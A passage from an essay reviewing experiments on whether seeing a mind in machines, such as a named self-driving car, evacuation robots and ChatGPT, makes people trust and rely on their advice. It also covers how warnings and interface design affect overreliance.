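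Traces are therefore most useful for problems whose answer follows from steps the reader can check, such as a calculation, a timetable or a short piece of code. The case for hiding them is stronger for judgements about people, morals or medical treatment, where either answer may have a plausible argument and the decisive fact may be missing from the text. It is also stronger for questions of recall and common sense. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) note in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* that traces often do little to improve answers to common-sense questions. In *Reasoning Theater*, it was on the recall questions that much of the trace came after the answer was settled.

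Models depend most on their written reasoning for hard problems, which most readers cannot check. Someone who asks about an easy sum can verify each step but hardly needs to, because she can work out the answer herself. Someone who asks about graduate-level chemistry may be able to judge little more than whether the reasoning sounds like a chemist's, even if it really did produce the answer.

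## Whether seeing a mind leads people to trust the advice

A reader who cannot check the chemistry in a machine's answer can only decide how far to trust the machine. Many people worry that seeing a mind in the machine makes this decision worse. In the simplest version of this worry, a cue such as a voice leads a person to attribute mental states to the machine, so she trusts it more and accepts more of its advice, including wrong advice.

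| Step | What it predicts | What would show that it is a cause |
|---|---|---|
| From cue to attribution | A machine with a name, a voice or a friendly manner seems to have more of a mind | Randomly give people versions with and without the cue |
| From attribution to trust | People who see more of a mind in a machine trust it more | Change people's beliefs about its mind but not about how well it works |
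| From trust to reliance | People who trust a machine more accept more of its outputs | Change people's trust, then count the right and wrong outputs they accept |

The experiments in which warmer chatbots seemed more humanlike are good evidence for the step from cue to attribution. The other two steps are harder to test. If researchers randomly give half of their participants a robot with a voice, and those people trust it more, the voice caused the extra trust. But it may not have done so by making the robot seem to have a mind, since people may assume that a company that paid for a good voice also paid for good software.

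Researchers often try to answer this with a mediation analysis, which checks how much of the cue's effect remains after accounting for each person's attributions. But researchers don't assign those attributions at random. Someone who loves gadgets may both see more of a mind in a robot and trust it more, and researchers could then wrongly conclude from the analysis that one led to the other.

Even if all three steps are real, the effect on reliance may be tiny. If the cue affects reliance only through attribution and trust, the correlation between cue and reliance is the product of the correlations along the way:

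r(cue, reliance) = r(cue, attribution) × r(attribution, trust) × r(trust, reliance)

With a correlation of 0.3 at every step, the cue and reliance would correlate at only 0.027.

### A car called Iris

Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014), in *The Mind in the Machine*, tested much of this chain in a driving simulator. They randomly assigned 100 people to drive an ordinary car, a car that could control its own steering and speed, or the same self-driving car with a woman's name, Iris, and a recorded human voice. In the unnamed self-driving car, the experimenter read almost the same script that Iris spoke, so both self-driving groups got the same information.

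After about six minutes, participants rated how smart the car was and how well it could feel what was happening around it, anticipate what was about to happen and plan a route. On a scale from 0 to 10, the ordinary car averaged 2.6, the unnamed self-driving car 5.9 and Iris 7.3. The gap between the two self-driving cars was 0.65 times the typical spread between individuals (effect size *d* = 0.65). By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

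On a second course, another vehicle pulled out and hit the participant's car. Drivers of Iris stayed calmer than drivers of the unnamed car, according to a measure that combined heart rate with ratings of how startled they looked on video (*d* = 0.68). They also had higher overall trust scores, which combined this measure with a questionnaire (*d* = 0.48), and they blamed the car and the people who made it less for the crash (*d* = 0.44).

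The name and voice clearly had some effect, but it is less clear that they increased trust. On the questionnaire alone, trust in the two self-driving cars did not differ significantly. The drivers of Iris may have been calmer because the voice felt like company. Calmness did not match reported trust elsewhere in the experiment either. People in the unnamed self-driving car reported much more trust than people in the ordinary car but were no calmer in the crash.

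No one had to accept or reject advice, either. The closest thing to a measure of reliance was the share of time people spent looking away from the road, which was 2.8% in the unnamed car and 2.7% in the car named Iris.

The questions about the car's mind are also a problem, because they measure perceived competence at least as much as a humanlike mind. A car that steers itself detects what is around it, so a driver could call it smart and good at anticipating events because it drove well. Waytz and colleagues found in a mediation analysis that these ratings accounted statistically for the effect on trust. But the analysis included the ordinary car, which scored far lower on both the ratings and trust, so much of the link may come from the difference between a car that drives itself and one that doesn't.

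### Following a robot through smoke

People can also rely heavily on a machine after seeing it perform badly. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) let participants see how a robot behaved in an ordinary task. They then set off fire alarms, released artificial smoke and watched whether people followed the robot's directions. According to CBS News, the researchers were surprised that all the volunteers followed it, regardless of how it had performed before.

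The researchers thought that participants saw the robot as an authority figure. Alan Wagner, one of the team, said that people seem to believe such robots "know more about the world than they really do". Knowing is a mental state, so these people are still, in a sense, attributing a mental state to the robot. But a person could believe that the robot knows the way out without supposing that it has feelings or cares whether she escapes.

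People were less likely to trust a faulty robot in the team's simulations without an emergency. If seeing a mind in the robot were the main cause of the overtrust, the emergency would have had to strengthen that impression. More plausibly, people in a smoky corridor have little time to look for another way out and follow whatever guidance is available. Some may also have followed the robot because they had just worked with it in an experiment and thought the researchers wanted them to. One of the researchers, quoted by GTRI, the Georgia Tech institute involved in the work, said, "We don't know why people trust or don't trust machines."

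*Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) found that people in a simulated evacuation were more likely to follow a robot's directions against the movement of an animated crowd if the robot explained them. The explanation may have made the robot seem more like a person, but it also gave people reason to think the robot had information the crowd didn't.

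### A robot that sees through a trick

Seeing more of a mind in a robot may even make people less cooperative. Thellman, Koenders and colleagues (2024), in *Does the Robot Know It Is Being Distracted?*, showed 155 people a video of a humanoid robot keeping track of a ball under one of two cups. A person twice distracted the robot and moved the ball while it wasn't looking. Of the participants, 19% expected the robot to find the ball. The researchers inferred that these participants thought the robot knew the person was deceiving it.

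Participants then played a game against a virtual version of the robot. In an earlier report of the experiment, Thellman and de Graaf describe the game as a negotiation over dividing resources, and write that the 19% were less willing to accept unfair offers. Someone who thinks a robot can recognize a trick may well think it can also trick people, or that it knows its offer is unfair and deserves a refusal.

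This counts against the idea that seeing a mind makes people more accepting in general. It counts less against the claim that it leads them to trust advice, because an opponent in a negotiation is not an adviser. A mind can be hostile, so seeing one in a machine should increase trust only if the machine also seems to be on the user's side.

The result is also based on about 29 people, who formed their belief themselves rather than being assigned it. When asked directly, they rated the robot's understanding of other minds no differently than other participants did. Some may have thought only that it had a sensor that could find the ball. In this experiment, seeing the robot locate the ball correctly changed people's ratings of its understanding but not how they played the game.

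### Intelligence, feelings and advice

Attributing thought to a machine and attributing feelings to it could affect trust in opposite ways. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 American adults which of two countries, such as Colombia and Germany, had the larger or smaller population. After each of 40 answers, participants saw a choice labelled as ChatGPT's, which actually came from people who had done the task earlier, and could change their answer.

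Participants also rated how capable ChatGPT was of ten states related to intelligence, such as reasoning and memory, and ten related to experience, such as fear and pleasure. On a scale from 1 to 100, ratings averaged 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience. When asked separately whether ChatGPT had conscious experiences, 43% gave the lowest possible answer.

People who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT took more of its advice. When its choice differed from theirs, they switched to its choice about 3 percentage points more often for every 10 additional points of attributed intelligence. People who attributed a greater capacity for experience to it switched slightly less often. Attributed consciousness had a correlation of −0.10 with switching, and the data were about 50 times more likely if there was no correlation than if there was a positive one.

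People who attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT said they trusted its advice more in general (a correlation of 0.25), and those who reported more trust also took more of its advice (0.41). If attributing consciousness affected advice-taking only through trust, the correlation between them should have been about +0.10 (0.25 × 0.41), but the actual correlation was negative. Researchers who had measured only stated trust would have concluded that seeing consciousness in ChatGPT makes people rely on it.

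Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may think an AI with emotions would be volatile or biased. They add that this could depend on the task. The ability to feel doesn't help an AI answer a question about the population of Colombia, but people might value it in an AI that gives advice about a failing marriage.

The researchers did not manipulate any of these attributions, so the link with intelligence may not be causal. For example, people who are bad at geography might think ChatGPT is more intelligent and also be more willing to switch. The ratings don't seem to have been a reaction to the advice, because they were similar whether people gave them before or after the task.

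The link also does not show that attributing intelligence causes overreliance. The advice was right about 62% of the time, almost exactly as often as participants' own first answers. It was therefore right in only about half of the cases where the two differed, so switching was no better or worse than keeping the first answer. Participants switched in 58% of those cases, and their accuracy rose only from 62.7% to 63.1%. People who happened to get more accurate advice were not significantly more likely to take it.

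### Machines, tools and companions

Chen and colleagues used their videos to change what people thought of language models, then measured reliance directly. The three videos, each under five minutes long, had the same narrator, introduction, conclusion and short account of how models learn from data. They differed in only one section, where the machine video explained how models generate text, the tool video described the tasks models are good for, and the companion video presented models as potential social partners with intentions of their own.

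In the first experiment, the companion video raised the mental capacities that people attributed to language models. The table gives averages on seven-point scales.

| Rating | After the companion video | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 capacities | 2.76 | 2.40 (all other groups) |
| Cognitive, such as remembering things | 5.00 | 4.47 (all other groups) |
| Emotional, such as having intentions | 2.15 | 1.62 (all other groups) |
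| Physiological, such as feeling tired | 1.14 | 1.12 (all other groups) |
| Humanlikeness | 2.62 | 2.15 (all other groups) |
| Trust in outputs | 4.31 | 4.77 (tool video) |

People who watched the companion video attributed the most mental capacities to language models. The video mentioned five of the 40 capacities, but the effect remained when the researchers left these out, so viewers were not just repeating what they had heard. Yet these viewers trusted the outputs less than people who watched the tool video, the opposite of what we would expect if seeing a mind led people to trust the advice.

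The second experiment took place nine months later, with 604 people who used language models at most once or twice a week. They answered factual questions with help from Theta, the fictional model from Kim and colleagues' experiment, which was again right half the time. Independently of whether they were right, half of its answers came with an explanation that contradicted them. In one response, the claim that people can dive at the sunken city of Port Royal was followed mid-paragraph by a mention that the government had completely banned diving there. The researchers had asked GPT-4o for contradictions that a careful reader would notice but someone skimming would miss.

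The companion video again raised the attributed capacities, but none of the videos significantly changed how often people agreed with Theta overall. The rates were 75.8% with no video, 75.1% after the machine video, 74.4% after the tool video and 76.6% after the companion video.

Contradictions reduced agreement more after the machine video than without a video. As in Kim and colleagues' experiment, people agreed less often when Theta contradicted itself. Across all groups, agreement averaged 85.2% for consistent responses and 62.3% for contradictory ones. After the machine video, the figures were 87.3% and 57.1%. Without a video, a contradiction cut the odds of agreement (the number of agreements for each disagreement) to about 35% of their level for a consistent response. After the machine video, it cut them to about 19%. The difference between these two drops was statistically significant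 (β = −0.587, *p* = 0.004).

The companion video changed people's beliefs about the model's mind, but it did not measurably change how much they relied on the model. The machine video changed their reliance without changing those beliefs. Both results would be surprising if people relied on a model mainly because they saw a mind in it. The machine video may have worked by making people expect mistakes or read more closely, which they can do without changing their view of whether the model has intentions.

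Attribution could still have a weak effect on agreement despite the companion result. In an exploratory analysis, Chen and colleagues found that people who attributed more cognitive capacities to language models agreed with Theta more often. Each extra point on the seven-point scale was associated with about 18% higher odds of agreement, while emotional capacities made no significant difference. This resembles the results with ChatGPT's supposed advice on populations. In the first experiment, the companion video raised cognitive ratings by about half a point. Even if the whole correlation were causal, that increase would raise agreement from 75.8% to only about 77.3%, which the experiment could easily have missed.

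Relying on a system may also affect how people see it. Among people who had watched the companion video, those who had already used Theta gave it lower cognitive ratings (5.41) than those who had not (5.83). The difference was similar among people who had watched the tool video. Working with a system that keeps contradicting itself seems to make people see it as less intelligent, so a correlation between attributed intelligence and reliance could reflect an effect in either direction.

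The machine video also did not make people more accurate, because Theta's right answers contained contradictions as often as its wrong ones. Participants were right roughly 45% of the time with either kind of response. The video would help only with a system that contradicts itself more often when it is wrong. Suppose 10% of a system's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones contain contradictions. If people responded to it as they did to Theta, those who had seen the machine video would accept 84% of the right answers and 75% of the wrong ones, compared with 83% and 76% for participants as a whole. That is a small improvement for five minutes of instruction.

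### Belief that the machine is good at the job

The rival explanation is that people rely on a machine because they think it is good at the task. A voice would then increase reliance only if it made the machine seem more competent, and people could rely just as much on a machine with no humanlike features. Lack and colleagues similarly argued that people defer to a system because they believe it knows better.

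Simply telling people that an AI is helping them can change how well they think they have done. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, gave people scrambled letters to rearrange into words. They told one group that the system would adjust the difficulty based on their mistakes, and another that an AI would adjust it by reading their heart rate and facial expressions through a webcam. They told a third group that the difficulty would not be adjusted. In fact, it was not adjusted for any group.

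Among the 255 people in the analysis, those who thought the system was responding to their mistakes expected to do better than the group without supposed help, and afterwards still thought they had done better. The more elaborate story about the webcam had no significant effect on either judgement. But in a second experiment, 100 people solved puzzles both with and without the supposed webcam AI, and rated their own performance higher when they thought it was helping. The supposed help did not significantly change how many mistakes people made in either experiment.

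These systems had no name or voice and did not converse, so people could probably believe they worked without seeing much of a mind in them. Kosch and colleagues did not measure whether anyone accepted wrong advice, but their results show that people can still believe an AI is competent after using one that does nothing. That belief could keep them relying on a useless system.

Competence and mind are hard to separate because some words describe both. Someone who says that ChatGPT "knows things" and "reasons" is attributing mental states to it and also saying that it will probably get the answer right. The positive correlations between attributed intelligence and advice-taking therefore fit both explanations, that people trust the advice because they see a mind or because they see competence. The negative or absent correlations for feelings and consciousness fit the competence explanation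 better, since those capacities are weak evidence that an answer is right.

An experiment could separate the effect of seeing a mind from the effect of perceived competence. It would tell participants that a system had been right in either 90% or 60% of past cases and, independently, describe it as having feelings and intentions or as having neither. If perceived competence matters most, people should respond strongly to the track record and hardly at all to the description. If seeing a mind has its own effect, the description should change how often people accept the advice even when the track record is the same. The researchers would also need to include some advice that participants could recognise as wrong, to distinguish overreliance from sensible reliance on a good system.

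### Framing, warnings and interface design

Warnings can lower trust without making people any surer when to rely on a system. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026), 500 American adults saw sample conversations in which a chatbot answered health questions. One group saw only the usual small notice that AI can make mistakes. The others first read a series of cards, each describing a risk and giving an example. In one example, a user asks how to prepare for starting a family with a partner, and the chatbot assumes the partner is a husband.

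People who read the cards trusted language models less for health information than those who saw only the notice (2.73 versus 3.13 on a five-point scale, *d* = −0.45). Cards about risks specific to health lowered trust more than cards about general risks (*d* = −0.26). Some participants also read cards explaining what causes the risks, for example that a model generates text according to probabilities and that its sources are hard to trace. These explanations had no significant further effect on trust (*d* = −0.21, *p* = 0.071), though a small effect remains possible.

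None of the cards significantly changed how confident people felt about deciding when to use a language model. Confidence averaged 3.85 among those who read cards and 3.97 among those who did not. Compared with the notice alone, the cards were associated with more confidence among people who knew more about AI and a larger fall in trust among people who knew less. That larger fall may be useful, because among people who saw only the notice, those with less understanding of language models trusted them more.

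The cards made people less inclined to prefer a chatbot to a search engine for medical questions and for help living with a condition such as arthritis. They did not significantly change preferences for emotional companionship, for which people favoured the chatbot whether or not they had read about its risks.

Zhou and colleagues measured attitudes without asking anyone to accept or reject a particular piece of medical advice. Lower trust could lead people to reject good advice as well as bad. Like the mechanism cards in their experiment, the machine video explained how models produce text and did not clearly lower stated trust. The two results seem to conflict because the video changed what people did when an answer contradicted itself, but the health experiment could not have detected such a change. The mechanism cards also had less to add because the people who received them were reading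 about risks as well.

Changing the interface affects reliance more directly than telling people what to think of the system. Zhou and colleagues review earlier experiments in which designers reduced overreliance by keeping a disclaimer on screen, highlighting uncertain wording or withholding a direct answer. They add that the effects vary with the task and the user, as did the effects of asking people to decide before seeing the advice.

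Contradictions could be a good target for such a design. Participants in the experiment with Theta spent about 77 seconds on questions with contradictory responses and 57 seconds on the others, yet they still agreed with most of the contradictory responses. An interface could mark the sentence about the diving ban and place it next to the answer that diving is possible. A user who only skimmed might then notice the conflict, whatever she thought about Theta's mind.
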